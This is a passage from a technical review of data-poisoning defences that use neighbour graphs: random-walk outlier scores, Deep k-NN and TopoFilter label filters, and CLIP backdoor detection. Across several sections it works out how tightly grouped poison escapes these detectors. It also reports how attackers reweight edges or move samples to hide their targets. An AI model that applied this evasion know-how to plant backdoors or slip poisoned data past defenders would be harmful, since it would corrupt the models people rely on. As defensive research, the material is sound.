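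Once the neighbour lists were built, PageRank took 0.8 seconds on a laptop for 60,000 images with k = 15, and recomputing the edge weights took another 0.9 seconds.

PageRank's ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with weighted in-degree, the total weight of the edges pointing to an image. The ranking mostly reflected edge weight even though the derivation for undirected graphs doesn't apply here, since these graphs were directed and the walk had restarts. Chau and colleagues suggest weighted in-degree as a substitute when speed matters. Seeds should make a bigger difference, as they do among the seven samples, but any test of PPR on poisoned data should include weighted in-degree as a baseline.

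## Random walks without seeds: R-graph

A defender with no trusted samples and no known poison has no seeds for a random walk, but can start the walk from every sample and flag the samples it rarely visits. This again relies on the isolation assumption, and the methods that use it come from general outlier detection rather than poisoning research.

### OutRank

*Outlier Detection Using Random Walks* (Moonesinghe and Tan, 2006) introduced OutRank. The method connects every pair of samples with an undirected edge weighted by their cosine similarity, then runs a random walk that jumps to a random sample with probability 0.1 at each step. The least visited samples are the most suspicious.

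The worked example has eleven points in the plane, nine in a small square and two some way off. The two distant points score 0.084 and 0.076, and the other nine score between 0.091 and 0.094. The walk contributes very little to these scores, because its stationary distribution on an undirected graph follows degree. The two distant points' shares of the total edge weight are already 0.083 and 0.075. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so a point at (20, 40) would score the same as the ordinary point at (2, 4).

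A second version of OutRank weights each edge by the number of similar samples that its two ends share. Moonesinghe and Tan wanted to catch small clusters of outliers, such as the traffic from a denial-of-service attack, so they tested both versions on artificial data with two normal clusters and 20 outliers in several small ones. Each method flagged as many samples as there were outliers. Both versions of OutRank found all 20 outliers, while distance to the k-th neighbour found 17 and the local outlier factor, which compares how densely packed a sample and its neighbours are, found 11. On network-intrusion data with 1,000 outliers among 11,000 records, about 89% of the samples OutRank flagged were outliers, against 25% for the local outlier factor and under 1% for distance, even though the other two methods used the best k for each dataset.

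This looks promising for grouped poison, but it depends on having an edge between almost every pair of samples. In such a graph, a member of a small cluster has strong edges to a few samples and weak ones to thousands, so its total edge weight is low. In a kNN graph, members of that cluster would link to one another and have about as many edges as any other sample. The full graph is also impractical for a large training set.

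### Sparse combinations as directed edges

*Provable Self-Representation Based Outlier Detection in a Union of Subspaces* (You, Robinson and Vidal, 2017) introduced R-graph, which doesn't use similarity. It assumes that ordinary samples (inliers) lie near a few low-dimensional subspaces, which are lines, planes or their higher-dimensional equivalents through the origin. Photographs of one face under different lighting roughly fit this assumption. Their pixels can differ a lot, but each photograph is close to a weighted sum of a few others.

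Suppose the inliers lie on a plane in three dimensions. Any two inliers that point in different directions can be combined to reproduce a third. Every combination of inliers stays on the plane, so reproducing an outlier off the plane takes at least one other outlier. Outliers therefore tend to be combinations of both inliers and outliers, while inliers can be reproduced from inliers alone.

For each sample xⱼ, R-graph looks for the coefficients r that minimise

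λ‖r‖₁ + ((1 − λ)/2)‖r‖₂² + (γ/2)‖xⱼ − Xr‖₂²

where the columns of X are all the samples, and xⱼ may not use itself. The first term makes most coefficients zero. The second spreads the weight over more samples, which keeps the graph from becoming too thin, and the third penalises a poor match. You and colleagues set λ to 0.95, so sparsity counts for most.

Each nonzero coefficient becomes a directed edge from xⱼ to the corresponding sample. The walk follows an edge with probability equal to the absolute value of its coefficient divided by the sum of the absolute values of all xⱼ's coefficients.

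Edge direction matters because inliers seldom have edges back to outliers. A walk that steps from an outlier to an inlier can therefore rarely return, so the outliers lose probability. If the edges were undirected, the walk could return, and how often it visited each node would again depend on little more than the node's degree. A directed kNN graph often has the same asymmetry. In the earlier example of twelve samples on a line, the stray at 11 has clean samples as its nearest neighbours, but it is not among the nearest neighbours of any clean sample.

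### Averaging the visits

R-graph starts the walk at each of the N samples with probability 1/N. If π₀ is this starting distribution, written as a row, then π₀Pᵗ gives the probabilities after t steps. The score is their average over the first T steps:

π̄ = (1/T) Σₜ π₀Pᵗ

with t running from 1 to T. You and colleagues used 1,000 steps and flagged the samples with the lowest averages.

The average is necessary because the probabilities may never settle. Suppose samples A and B point only to each other, and C points only to A. After one step from an even start, A has probability 2/3 and B has 1/3, and these two values swap at every later step. Their averages both approach 1/2, and C's approaches zero, which is correct for a sample that nothing points to.

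PageRank solves the same problem with restarts. But if the walk can restart at any sample, every sample keeps a score of at least α/N, so outliers never reach zero. You et al. avoided restarts because their proof relies on outliers scoring exactly zero. A defender who only wants a ranking may not need exact zeros.

### When the method is guaranteed to work

You et al. prove that R-graph identifies every outlier correctly if three conditions hold, provided that the walk also runs for ever and the defender flags only samples that score exactly zero.

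Each inlier must use only samples from its own subspace. Suppose an inlier is approximated using only the other samples in its subspace, and δ is the direction of the remaining error. With all samples scaled to length one, some other sample in the subspace must align with δ more closely than any sample outside it, by a margin greater than (1 − λ)/λ, which is 0.053 when λ is 0.95. This is more likely when there are many inliers and the outliers are far from them. A clean-label poisoned image next to its target in the vector space could violate the condition, and if inliers then point to it, the walk can return to it.

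The inliers in each subspace must also be able to reach one another along directed edges. In another form of the antihub problem, a clean sample that no other sample uses will score zero and look like an outlier, however ordinary it is.

The last condition is that every subset of the outliers must have at least one edge leading out of the subset. You et al. explain that if a set of outliers points only to its own members, its pattern of edges is the same as that of the inliers, and the method cannot detect it.

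### Tests on photographs

You and colleagues tested R-graph on three image collections. In Extended Yale B, the inliers were all 64 photographs of each of one or three people, taken under different lighting. In Coil-100, they were 72 views of each of one, four or seven objects. Both tests used raw pixels. In Caltech-256, the inliers were up to 150 images from each of one, three or five categories. This test used vectors from a late layer of a trained network, so its input was the closest of the three to a poison detector's.

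The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), averaged over 50 trials. AUC is the probability that a method rates a random outlier as more suspicious than a random inlier, so guessing gives 0.5. "Coefficient size" is ℓ1-thresholding, which computes similar sparse combinations but uses no random walk and flags samples whose coefficients are large in total.

| Inliers | Share of outliers | OutRank | Coefficient size | R-graph |
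|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale B, one person | 25% or 35% (the paper gives both) | 0.536 | 0.844 | 0.986 |
| Yale B, three people | 15% | 0.519 | 0.848 | 0.985 |
| Caltech-256, one category | 50% | 0.897 | 0.772 | 0.948 |
| Caltech-256, three categories | 50% | 0.574 | 0.810 | 0.929 |
| Caltech-256, five categories | 50% | 0.407 | 0.774 | 0.913 |
| Coil-100, one object | 50% | 0.836 | 0.991 | 0.997 |
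| Coil-100, four objects | 25% | 0.613 | 0.992 | 0.996 |
| Coil-100, seven objects | 15% | 0.570 | 0.991 | 0.996 |

R-graph had the highest AUC of the eight methods in every test. OutRank did little better than chance on faces, probably because images of two people in the same light can have higher cosine similarity than images of one person in two lights. The gap between the last two columns roughly measures what the walk adds. It is 0.12 to 0.18 on faces and Caltech-256 but less than 0.01 on Coil-100, where coefficient size was already enough to detect the outliers.

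The lead over the other baselines also varied. Outlier Pursuit, which fits a single low-dimensional structure to all the inliers, reached 0.972 and 0.968 on faces but only 0.629 with five Caltech-256 categories. The Caltech-256 comparison is more relevant to training data with many classes.

There are practical reasons to be cautious about these scores. You et al. tuned γ separately for each collection, which is hard for a defender without labelled outliers, though on faces R-graph did well over a wide range of settings. It also did well there with as few as 1% outliers, but poison can be thousands of times rarer. Each sample needs its own optimisation over all the others. The whole method took 0.27 seconds for 226 small photographs, against 0.02 for OutRank, and would take far longer for a million samples.

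A more serious gap is in how they chose the outliers. In Yale B and Coil-100, they took at most one image from each of the other people or objects. In Caltech-256, the outliers came from a "clutter" category of assorted pictures. None of the tests deliberately included a group of similar outliers, so the tests were unlikely to reveal the failure that the theory predicts.

### A closed group keeps its share

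That failure occurs in the example of twelve samples on a line. With k = 3, the four poisoned copies near 20 have only one another as neighbours, so a walk that starts among them never leaves. The next table gives the long-run averages on the directed kNN graph when the walk is equally likely to start at any sample. All edges have the same weight, except that two samples tied for third-nearest neighbour share the weight of one edge.

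| Sample | Long-run score |
|---|---|
| Clean, at 3 | 0.167 |
| Clean, at 2 and 4, each | 0.119 |
| Clean, at 1 and 5, each | 0.083 |
| Clean, at 0 and 6, each | 0.048 |
| Alone, at 11 | 0 |
| Poisoned, near 20, each | 0.083 |

The stray passes its probability to the clean samples and receives none in return. The four poisoned samples together keep the 4/12 of the probability they started with, so each scores the same as two of the clean samples and higher than two others. A defender working up from the lowest score would flag the stray and the clean samples at either end of the line before any poisoned ones.

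The appendix of You et al. gives the general rule. A closed group of m samples ends up with a share (m + h)/N of the probability, where h is the sum, over all samples outside every closed group, of the probability that a walk starting at that sample ends in this group. Even when h = 0, the group's members average 1/N, the same as the whole dataset, so a group of any size can look normal without a single edge from a clean sample.

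Restarts at random samples don't help. If the group has no incoming edges and its share is q, then q = αm/N + (1 − α)q, which again gives q = m/N. Restarting only at trusted clean samples would reduce the share to zero, but the defender would then need seeds.

A larger k can add links that lead out of the group. With k = 4, each poisoned sample must also link to the stray at 11, which links only to clean samples, and all five scores fall to zero. But 250 poisoned copies could fill one another's neighbour lists for any k up to 249. R-graph's own edges can also stay within such a group, because near-identical samples can reproduce one another almost perfectly.

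In practice, the group doesn't have to be closed to keep most of its score. Suppose 250 poisoned samples have 20 outgoing edges each, with equal weight, and one of these 5,000 edges leads to a clean sample. The guarantee can apply, since the walk will eventually escape. But if the walk moves about evenly inside the group, it escapes on only about one step in 5,000. After R-graph's 1,000 steps, the averaged scores would still leave the group about 91% of its original share.

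Real kNN graphs show a related tendency, with images in tight neighbourhoods scoring higher on PageRank. Chau and colleagues ran PageRank on UMAP's graphs and measured each image's clustering coefficient, the share of ordered pairs of its neighbours that are joined by an edge. The coefficient correlated with PageRank at 0.44 on handwritten digits and 0.51 on clothing. Their data contained no poison, but if tightly grouped poison followed the same pattern, a defender who flags low scores would find it harder to catch. Detectors such as CleanBase start from the opposite assumption and look for dense groups directly.

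### Walking over clusters

*Clustered Hierarchical Anomaly and Outlier Detection Algorithms* (Ishaq, Howard and Daniels, 2021) introduces CHAODA, which runs a random walk over clusters of samples. CHAODA repeatedly splits the data in two to build a tree of clusters, selects some clusters from the tree, and draws an edge between any two that overlap. Edges between clusters with nearby centres get larger weights. The walk runs separately in each connected component, and every sample in a rarely visited cluster gets a high anomaly score.

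Using clusters makes the graph much smaller, but poisoned clusters in a component of their own would still look about as well visited as clean ones. This is because CHAODA adds up a cluster's long-run visits over every possible starting cluster in its component, and these totals average one in a component of any size. If all the poison fell into a single cluster that overlapped no other, the walk wouldn't run on it, because Ishaq and colleagues use the walk only in components with at least two clusters.

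CHAODA combines the walk with five other scores, one of which compensates for this weakness by treating samples in small components as more anomalous. That would help find a small isolated group of poisoned samples, but clean data can also break into small components.

Ishaq and colleagues report that CHAODA had the best AUC, or was within 0.02 of it, on 16 of 18 test datasets. They trained the part that selects clusters on six other datasets with known anomalies. The results are for the combined score, so they are only weak evidence about the walk itself. Because the walk requires a lot of computation, they used it only when the number of clusters was below the larger of 128 and the square root of the number of samples.

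### Attacks on random-walk detectors

None of these experiments included an attacker. *Coupled-Space Attacks against Random-Walk-based Anomaly Detection* (Lai, Waniek and colleagues, 2023) measured how much an attacker could reduce detection. One of its detectors was close to OutRank. It joined two samples if their similarity exceeded a threshold, ran PageRank with restarts at any sample, and flagged the samples with the lowest scores. Without an attack, its AUC was 0.98 on network-intrusion records (KDD-99) and 0.90 on handwritten digits (MNIST).

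The attacker knew the data and the detector and wanted 20 anomalous samples to go undetected. In the first set of experiments, the attacker could add, remove or reweight edges directly, with a budget set as a percentage of the 20 targets' total number of edges. The table shows the share of targets that the detector missed when it used cosine similarity and the attack computed PageRank scores exactly.

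| Budget | KDD-99, 5% of samples flagged | MNIST, 10% of samples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 4.5% | 0% |
| 20% | 24.5% | 13.5% |
| 40% | 62.0% | 51.5% |
| 60% | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| 100% | 87.5% | 99.5% |

Edges added at random had little effect. Even with the full budget, the detector missed only 8.5% of the targets on KDD-99 and 5% on MNIST. A ranking can therefore withstand accidental changes and still fail under deliberate ones, so the stable rankings that Chau and colleagues found across values of k are evidence only of robustness to accidental changes. Lai and colleagues also prove that finding the best set of edge changes is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. This doesn't protect the detector, because an approximate search was good enough, as the table shows.

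When the defender builds the graph from features, an attacker can't edit the edges and has to change samples instead. Lai and colleagues left the 20 targets as they were and altered other samples, so that the targets' edges changed when the defender built the graph. This is harder because moving one sample affects all of its edges, including ones the attacker would rather keep. The attack worked less well than editing edges directly, but it still lowered the targets' anomaly scores and let more of them escape detection.

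Switching to a detector without a graph may not solve the problem. On KDD-99, the samples that Lai and colleagues altered to mislead the walk also lowered the targets' anomaly scores under three detectors the attack had not used. The reductions reached 48% for isolation forest, 34% for a detector based on a variational autoencoder, and 6% for ECOD, which looks for extreme values in each feature.

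Lai and colleagues did not test R-graph or a kNN graph, so the percentages may not carry over. But someone who poisons training data has similar control over the graph, because the samples they insert change it.

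## Samples whose neighbours carry other labels: Deep k-NN and TopoFilter

Random walks don't use labels, so an attacker can flip the label of an ordinary sample without changing its score. A vote among the sample's neighbours checks the label directly. Paudice and colleagues used such a vote against flipped labels, and Deep k-NN uses a similar one against clean-label poisoning, where every label looks correct.

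### How a label vote finds correctly labelled poison

Peri, Gupta, Huang and colleagues introduced Deep k-NN in *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*. It finds each training sample's k nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance between vectors from a network's penultimate layer, the last one before the classification layer. It deletes the sample unless the sample's label is the most common among those neighbours or tied for most common. Paudice and colleagues changed the label instead, but that would make no sense here, because the attacker altered the image and the label is right.

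Like the altered frogs around an airplane in the earlier example, the poisoned images have to be near a target from another class, so most of their neighbours carry that class's label.

Peri and colleagues tested the defence against two attacks of this kind. Feature collision, the dog-and-fish attack of Shafahi and colleagues, moves each poisoned image as close to the target as possible. The convex polytope attack arranges several poisoned images around the target, so that the target lies inside the shape they span. If a linear final layer classifies all of these poisoned images as frogs, it must classify the target as a frog too. The attack can succeed even if no single poisoned image is very close to the target, which helps an attacker who doesn't know the exact network.

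### When the poison wins the vote

Suppose eight airplanes lie on a line at 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 12, 13 and 14, and all the ordinary frogs lie beyond 30. The attacker targets an airplane at 10, which is not in the training data, by inserting three poisoned frogs at 9.9, 10.0 and 10.1. The table gives the votes for the three frogs and for the two airplanes next to them.

| k | Votes on each poisoned frog | Result | Votes on the airplanes at 9 and 11 | Result |
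|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 frog, 1 airplane | kept | 2 frog, 1 airplane | deleted |
| 5 | 2 frog, 3 airplane | deleted | 3 frog, 2 airplane | deleted |
| 7 | 2 frog, 5 airplane | deleted | 3 frog, 4 airplane | kept |

With k = 3, the defence makes things worse because it keeps all the poisoned samples and deletes the two clean airplanes that would have done most to stop the boundary from moving.

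Each member of a tight group of n poisoned samples has n − 1 poisoned neighbours, so clean neighbours from one other class outnumber them once k is at least 2n − 1. A clean sample beside the group can have all n poisoned samples as neighbours, so it is safe only when k is at least 2n. Peri and colleagues recommend a k of more than 2n. The poison's label could still be the most common if the other neighbours came from many classes, but Peri and colleagues found that neighbourhoods usually contained only two classes.

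A larger k doesn't always help the defender. If the attacker put ten frogs into the same small space, each would have nine poisoned neighbours, with only eight airplanes to vote against them. Any k above 17 would bring in ordinary frogs, which also vote "frog". The attacker therefore needs to outnumber only the clean members of the target's class.

### The tests on CIFAR-10

For the feature collision attack, Peri and colleagues used a modified AlexNet (an early image classifier) and 16 sets of 50 poisoned images, with k = 5,000. For the convex polytope attack, they pretrained networks on 48,000 images and fine-tuned them on 500. They used 102 sets of five poisoned images, with k = 50.

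The second test covered eight network architectures. The attacker had designed the poison on networks with six of these architectures but different weights, and had not used the other two, DenseNet121 and ResNet18. The results of both tests include only poison that worked against an undefended network.

| Defence | Feature collision: poison removed | Clean images lost | Convex polytope: poison removed | Clean images lost |
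|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 510 of 510 | 4.3% |
| Distance from class centre | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 509 of 510 | 9.1% |
| One-class SVM | 168 of 800 | 1.0% | 114 of 510 | 7.1% |
| Random deletion | 84 of 800 | 10.0% | 47 of 510 | 10.0% |

The second method deletes a fixed share of each class, starting with the samples furthest from the class mean. The one-class SVM learns a boundary around each class and deletes samples outside it.

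After Deep k-NN filtered the training data, none of the attacks succeeded, even though one poisoned image remained. Adversarial training, which trains the network on deliberately perturbed images and deletes nothing, stopped 98.6% of the convex polytope attacks, but test accuracy fell to about 85%, compared with 94% with Deep k-NN.

Even so, most of the deleted images were clean. In the convex polytope test, losing 4.3% of the clean images meant losing about 21 of them for every five poisoned ones, so roughly one in five deleted images was poisoned. If the feature collision test used the standard CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000 images, the share was about one in seven. Losing these clean images matters little to a defender who only wants a safe model.

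Distance from the class centre performed better on the convex polytope attack than its results suggest. The figures are consistent with deleting five images from each of the ten classes, although only one class contained poison. That rule would remove 45 clean images from the other nine classes however well it ranked the images. The feature collision results are stronger evidence of a weakness, because there the method found only half the poison.

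The source of the vectors matters more. In both tests, the defender had a network trained on clean images and used it to look for poison in the data for the next stage of training. This suits someone who downloads a trusted pretrained network and fine-tunes it on doubtful data. A defender who has only the suspect data would have to train on the poison first. As Shafahi and colleagues found, that training can move poisoned images back among those with their own label, where the vote would keep them.

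Peri and colleagues acknowledge that the defence may work less well if the poisoned samples don't cluster near the target's class. They present the defence as a baseline that should prompt stronger attacks.

### Choosing k and balancing the classes

The rule k > 2n isn't much use by itself, because the defender doesn't know n. Peri and colleagues therefore varied k in the convex polytope test, expressing it as a multiple of the largest class size, which was 50. Success approached its maximum at 0.2 times the class size, or k = 10, which is twice the number of poisoned images. The attack failed on every architecture when k was at least the class size. Accuracy began to fall when k exceeded about twice the class size, because the defence was deleting too many clean images, and it dropped sharply above four times the class size.

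The Deep k-NN paper recommends a k of one to two times the class size. If k is smaller, poisoned samples in a tight group can fill one another's neighbourhoods. If it is larger, a sample's neighbourhood can contain its entire class plus most of a competing one, and the vote is then weak evidence about the sample itself.

This makes the vote much less local than it usually is in a kNN graph. With 50,000 images, 5,000 in each class, setting k = 5,000 produces 250 million directed edges, and each sample's neighbourhood covers a tenth of the dataset. If a clean subgroup lies nearer to another class than to the rest of its own, every sample in it could be outvoted.

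The vote also needs enough clean samples in the target's class. Peri and colleagues set k to 100 and shrank that class while leaving the others at full size. The defence became less reliable once the class had fewer than about 70% as many images as the others. Duplicating its images until the class was as large as the others brought the defence's success rate close to 100% at every size they tried.

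Copying can protect the poison if it belongs to the small class. Suppose that class has 10 images, the others have 100, and the defender balances them by using ten copies of each small-class image. Every poisoned image then has nine identical neighbours. With k = 100, six poisoned images close together would, with their copies, supply 59 of the 100 votes on each of them, so all six would survive. The experiment didn't cover this case because the poison belonged to a full-size class.

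### TopoFilter: staying connected to the rest of the class

In *A Topological Filter for Learning with Label Noise*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) introduce TopoFilter, a method designed for wrong labels in general. It checks whether each sample connects to the main body of its own class. A vote counts the neighbours' labels but does not measure how samples with the same label connect.

TopoFilter first links each training sample to its nearest neighbours, whatever their labels. Wu and colleagues call this a mutual graph, but they define it as a union graph. The method then removes every edge between samples with different labels. This leaves a separate graph for each label, and TopoFilter keeps only the largest connected component of each.

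The order of these steps matters. Because the method searches for neighbours among all samples, a mislabelled sample in the middle of another class usually loses every edge and drops out. If the method searched only among samples with the same label, even a mislabelled sample would have k edges.

TopoFilter then finds each remaining sample's nearest neighbours among the samples that remain, and drops the sample if the share of them with its label is below a threshold, ζ. This vote mainly removes samples at the edges of the components, where wrong labels are more likely to survive. In their experiments, Wu and colleagues used four neighbours for the components, 32 for the vote, and ζ = 0.5.

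TopoFilter repeats the whole procedure during training. The network first trains for a few rounds on all the data, because networks tend to learn useful features before they memorise wrong labels. TopoFilter then selects samples using the network's current vectors, trains the network on them, and uses the new vectors for the next selection. Each selection starts from the full dataset, so a sample dropped earlier can return.

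The three poisoned frogs passed the k-NN vote with k = 3, but TopoFilter drops them because they have no edges to the ordinary frogs and form a separate component of three. However, the frogs also fill the gap between the airplanes at 9 and 11, which splits the airplanes into two components of four. Keeping only one of these would discard half the airplanes. Such a split is less likely in a space with many dimensions, where edges can usually go around a small group.

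Connectivity can find poison even when all of a sample's neighbours share its label. Suppose all twelve samples in the earlier example, including the four poisoned copies near 20, had the same label. A vote would keep them all. With k = 3, the copies form one component and the seven clean samples and the stray at 11 form a larger one, so TopoFilter would delete exactly the four copies. With k = 4, each copy also links to the stray, which joins all twelve samples into one component, so TopoFilter would keep the copies. TopoFilter would also delete a tight group of clean samples if they formed a separate, smaller component.

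### What the purity guarantee assumes

Wu and colleagues define the purity of a kept sample as the probability that its label is correct, given its position. They prove a guarantee for two classes under four assumptions:

- The data lie within a bounded region.
- The probability of each true label changes continuously from place to place.
- The region where a given label is clearly the more likely one is a single connected piece.
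- Each label flips with a probability below one half, which depends on the true label but not on the sample's position.

With enough data, and with k growing at a suitable rate as the data grows, the least pure sample that TopoFilter keeps is, with high probability, purer than the least pure sample in the original data. The minimum gain in purity increases with ζ, and is about 0.91 if 20% of labels flip in each direction and ζ is 0.75. Before filtering, the worst samples can have a purity of zero because they lie where their label is never right. A second theorem shows that the method keeps most of the data in regions where one label is clearly more likely.

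The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, and it covers a single round of selection, not the repeated loop. The third assumption also rules out some ordinary classes. If a class consists of daylight and night-time photographs with no edges between them, TopoFilter keeps only the larger group.

Poisoning violates the fourth assumption. An attacker chooses which samples to alter and where to put them, so the chance that a label is wrong depends heavily on the sample's position.

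### Results with noisy labels

The table gives test accuracy, in per cent, for a ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Uniform noise changes a label to any other class with equal probability. Pair noise always changes a given label to the same other class, as when people confuse similar things. "Best alternative" is the highest score among twelve other published methods.

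| Data and noise | No filter | Best alternative | Largest component only | TopoFilter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40% uniform | 81.8 | 86.6 | 86.0 | 87.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 80% uniform | 42.0 | 45.3 | 43.0 | 45.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% pair | 84.9 | 86.2 | 85.4 | 87.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% uniform | 50.4 | 61.3 | 57.3 | 62.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% pair | 42.3 | 61.9 | 58.3 | 62.4 |

TopoFilter had the highest accuracy in all 14 combinations of dataset and noise that Wu and colleagues tried, but it beat the best alternative by only 0.3 to 1.7 points. Keeping the largest component without the vote never beat the best alternative. Adding the vote raised accuracy by 4.7 points on CIFAR-100 with 40% uniform noise, so much of TopoFilter's success comes from the vote, which Deep k-NN also uses.

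TopoFilter was also tested on Clothing1M, a collection of pictures from shopping websites in which about 38% of the labels are wrong. It reached 74.1% accuracy, against 73.5% for the next best method and 68.9% without filtering. The label errors came from real websites and probably depend on what the pictures show, so TopoFilter seems to tolerate some violation of its fourth assumption.

### Signed relations between samples

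Both methods treat a sample as either a neighbour or not. *Neural Relation Graph* (Kim, Yun and Song, 2023) instead gives every pair of samples a relation, a number whose size is their similarity and whose sign is positive if their labels match and negative if they differ. Two samples are similar if their vectors point in similar directions and the network would probably put them in the same class.

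Kim and colleagues divide the samples into a suspected and an unsuspected set, looking for the split with the most conflict between the two. They don't simply score each sample by the total size of its negative relations minus the total of its positive ones, because a clean sample next to mislabelled ones would then look suspicious, like the airplanes at 9 and 11. Finding the best split is NP-hard, so they improve it in rounds. In each round, a sample's score rises if it conflicts with unsuspected samples or agrees with suspected ones, and falls if it does the opposite.

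Suppose the eight airplanes and three poisoned frogs all have a similarity of 1 to one another, and nothing else is close. At first, each frog has eight conflicts and two agreements, so it scores 8 − 2 = 6, while each airplane scores 3 − 7 = −4. The frogs become suspects, so in the next round their agreements with one another count against them, and the airplanes' conflicts with them count in the airplanes' favour. Each frog now scores 8 + 2 = 10, and each airplane scores −3 − 7 = −10.

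With ten poisoned frogs, the same process gives the wrong result. Each frog starts at 8 − 9 = −1 and each airplane at 10 − 7 = 3, so the airplanes look suspicious instead. After the next round, the scores are −17 for the frogs and 17 for the airplanes, because the rounds reinforce the initial result whether or not it was right.

Kim and colleagues ignore the labels when they look for outliers. They add up each sample's similarity to the others and treat a sample with a low total as an outlier. An image with the wrong label still has many similar images, so this separates it from an image that doesn't belong in the dataset at all. A tight group of poisoned samples with matching labels could pass both the outlier test and the test for wrong labels.

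In their main experiment, they changed 8% of the labels in ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million images, to the class that another trained network ranked second most likely. Average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, was 0.526 for their method and 0.484 for the best of six others. To catch 95% of the wrong labels (about 94,000), their method would also have to flag about 30% of the correct ones (roughly 350,000), compared with 48% for the best alternative.

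The method also performed best on audio clips, film reviews, and real label errors that human experts had found in ImageNet's validation images. It still outperformed the other methods when it used only a random 1% of the training images. All the experiments were on classification, and none included an attacker.

### Unusual labels as conditional anomalies

These methods address a special case of an older problem, conditional anomaly detection, which looks for values that are unusual given the other values in the same record. Valko illustrates it with a young patient who receives a high dose of a drug. Many patients are young and many receive that dose, but the combination is unusual because other patients of that age receive less. In a label vote, the representation corresponds to the age and the label to the dose.

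Valko describes two kinds of ordinary sample that cause problems. Fringe points lie at the edge of their class, where few samples share their label. Isolated points are far from all other samples, so there is little evidence about which label they should have. Neighbours can outvote the label of either kind even when it is correct, and these samples are probably a large part of the clean data that label-based filters delete.

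He also points out that a nearest-neighbour check treats a cluster of anomalies as normal because it uses only the nearest neighbours, so he prefers methods that spread labels through the whole graph. He wanted to rank cases so that doctors could review the strangest ones, whereas research on wrong labels is mostly meant to improve a classifier's accuracy.

### Why random errors are easier than chosen poison

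When labels flip at random, the errors scatter. In a dataset with two classes and 20% of labels flipped, the chance that at least five of a sample's nine nearest neighbours have wrong labels is about 2%. An attacker can instead place six poisoned samples close together, so that the other five are a majority of each one's nine neighbours and the filter keeps all six. In a dataset of a million samples, those six are only 0.0006%. A filter that can handle 20% random noise may therefore fail against a much smaller amount of poison.

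The measure of success also differs. Wu and colleagues measured test accuracy, which improves with each wrong label the filter removes and falls little because of the few it misses. A backdoor may leave accuracy almost unchanged, as in Gu and colleagues' stop-sign experiment, so a filter could match TopoFilter's accuracy and still leave a working backdoor. Wu and colleagues mention poisoning as one source of wrong labels but didn't test it.

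The noise experiments show that a network's vectors can stay informative when many labels are wrong, which a label-based detector needs. They also give some idea of how the methods would cope with an attacker who flips labels without planning which ones. The Deep k-NN tests are better evidence about poisoning because they used real attacks, but those attacks were not designed to evade a vote among neighbours.

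### When neighbours agree or there are no labels

A label vote misses poisoned samples whose neighbours share their label. This happens when an attacker adds a trigger to samples of the target class and the defender uses an outside encoder whose output the trigger barely changes.

The neighbour vote can also miss poisoned samples whose labels are wrong. With an outside encoder, the vote should catch a stop sign with a sticker and the label "speed limit". But if a network trained on the poisoned data groups such signs together, their neighbours all share the wrong label and the vote misses them. TopoFilter could still drop the group if it has no edges to the real speed-limit signs, but a few such edges would be enough for TopoFilter to keep the group.

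Some training data have no class labels. In the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, the poisoned documents were plain text and the model was trained to predict the next token, so there were no labels to compare between neighbours. Conditional anomaly detection doesn't require a class label and could use a picture's caption or the answer to a prompt instead. But two correct captions can be worded differently, so the defender would need a measure of how far captions conflict.

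## Samples in sparse neighbourhoods: backdoors in image-text training

CLIP (contrastive language-image pretraining) trains a model on pictures and their captions, usually from the web. One network turns pictures into vectors, and another turns captions into vectors in the same space. Within each batch, training pulls a picture towards its own caption and pushes it away from the other captions. The pictures have no class labels, and captions can't replace them because two pictures of the same thing rarely have the same caption, so a neighbour vote has no labels to count.

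To classify a picture, the trained model compares it with one caption per class, such as "a photo of a banana", and picks the closest. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025), Huang, Erfani and colleagues planted a backdoor by adding a small black-and-white patch to 0.01% of the training pictures and giving those pictures banana captions. The model then classified every test picture with the patch as a banana.

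In the trained model's vector space, the poisoned pictures had much sparser neighbourhoods than clean ones. This fits the isolation assumption, so Huang and colleagues tried scores from general outlier detection.

### Three local scores

The simplest score is k-dist(q), the distance from a sample q to its k-th nearest neighbour. A large value is suspicious, but some clean data are naturally spread out, and a fixed cut-off will flag them too.

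The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) corrects for this by comparing a sample's distance with those of its neighbours:

SLOF(q) = (1/k) Σₒ k-dist(q)/k-dist(o)

where o runs over the k nearest neighbours of q. A value near 1 means that q is about as crowded as its neighbours, and a larger value means that it is less crowded.

For example, nine samples could lie on a line, with four close together at 0, 1, 2 and 3, four widely spaced at 30, 40, 50 and 60, and a stray at 8. With k = 2, the scores are:

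| Sample | Distance to second neighbour | SLOF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, each | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0 and 3, each | 2 | 2 |
| Stray, at 8 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 40 and 50, each | 10 | 0.75 |
| 30 and 60, each | 20 | 2 |

By distance alone, all four widely spaced samples look more suspicious than the stray. But SLOF ranks the stray first, because its distance is 6 while its neighbours at 3 and 2 have distances of only 2 and 1, so its score is (6/2 + 6/1)/2 = 4.5.

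The dimensionality-aware outlier score (DAO) also takes account of how quickly the number of samples grows with distance:

DAO(q) = (1/k) Σₒ (k-dist(q)/k-dist(o))^LID(o)

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is the limit of rF′(r)/F(r) as r shrinks to zero, where F(r) is the share of samples within distance r of a point. When F(r) is proportional to rᵐ, LID equals m, so evenly spread samples have a LID of 1 on a line and 2 on a plane. Doubling the radius takes in twice as many samples on a line but four times as many on a plane, and raising the ratio to the power of LID accounts for this difference. SLOF is the special case in which every LID is 1.

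### Tests on millions of captioned pictures

The main experiments used CC3M, a public collection of captioned web pictures. Many links had expired, which left 2.3 million pairs. Huang and colleagues tested ten attacks, poisoning 0.01% to 0.1% of the pairs (about 230 to 2,300). The triggers included patches, photo filters, slight warping and a faint overlay of another picture. In the clean-label attack, the patch appeared only on pictures whose captions already mentioned bananas. A targeted attack used no trigger and paired one chosen picture with many different banana captions.

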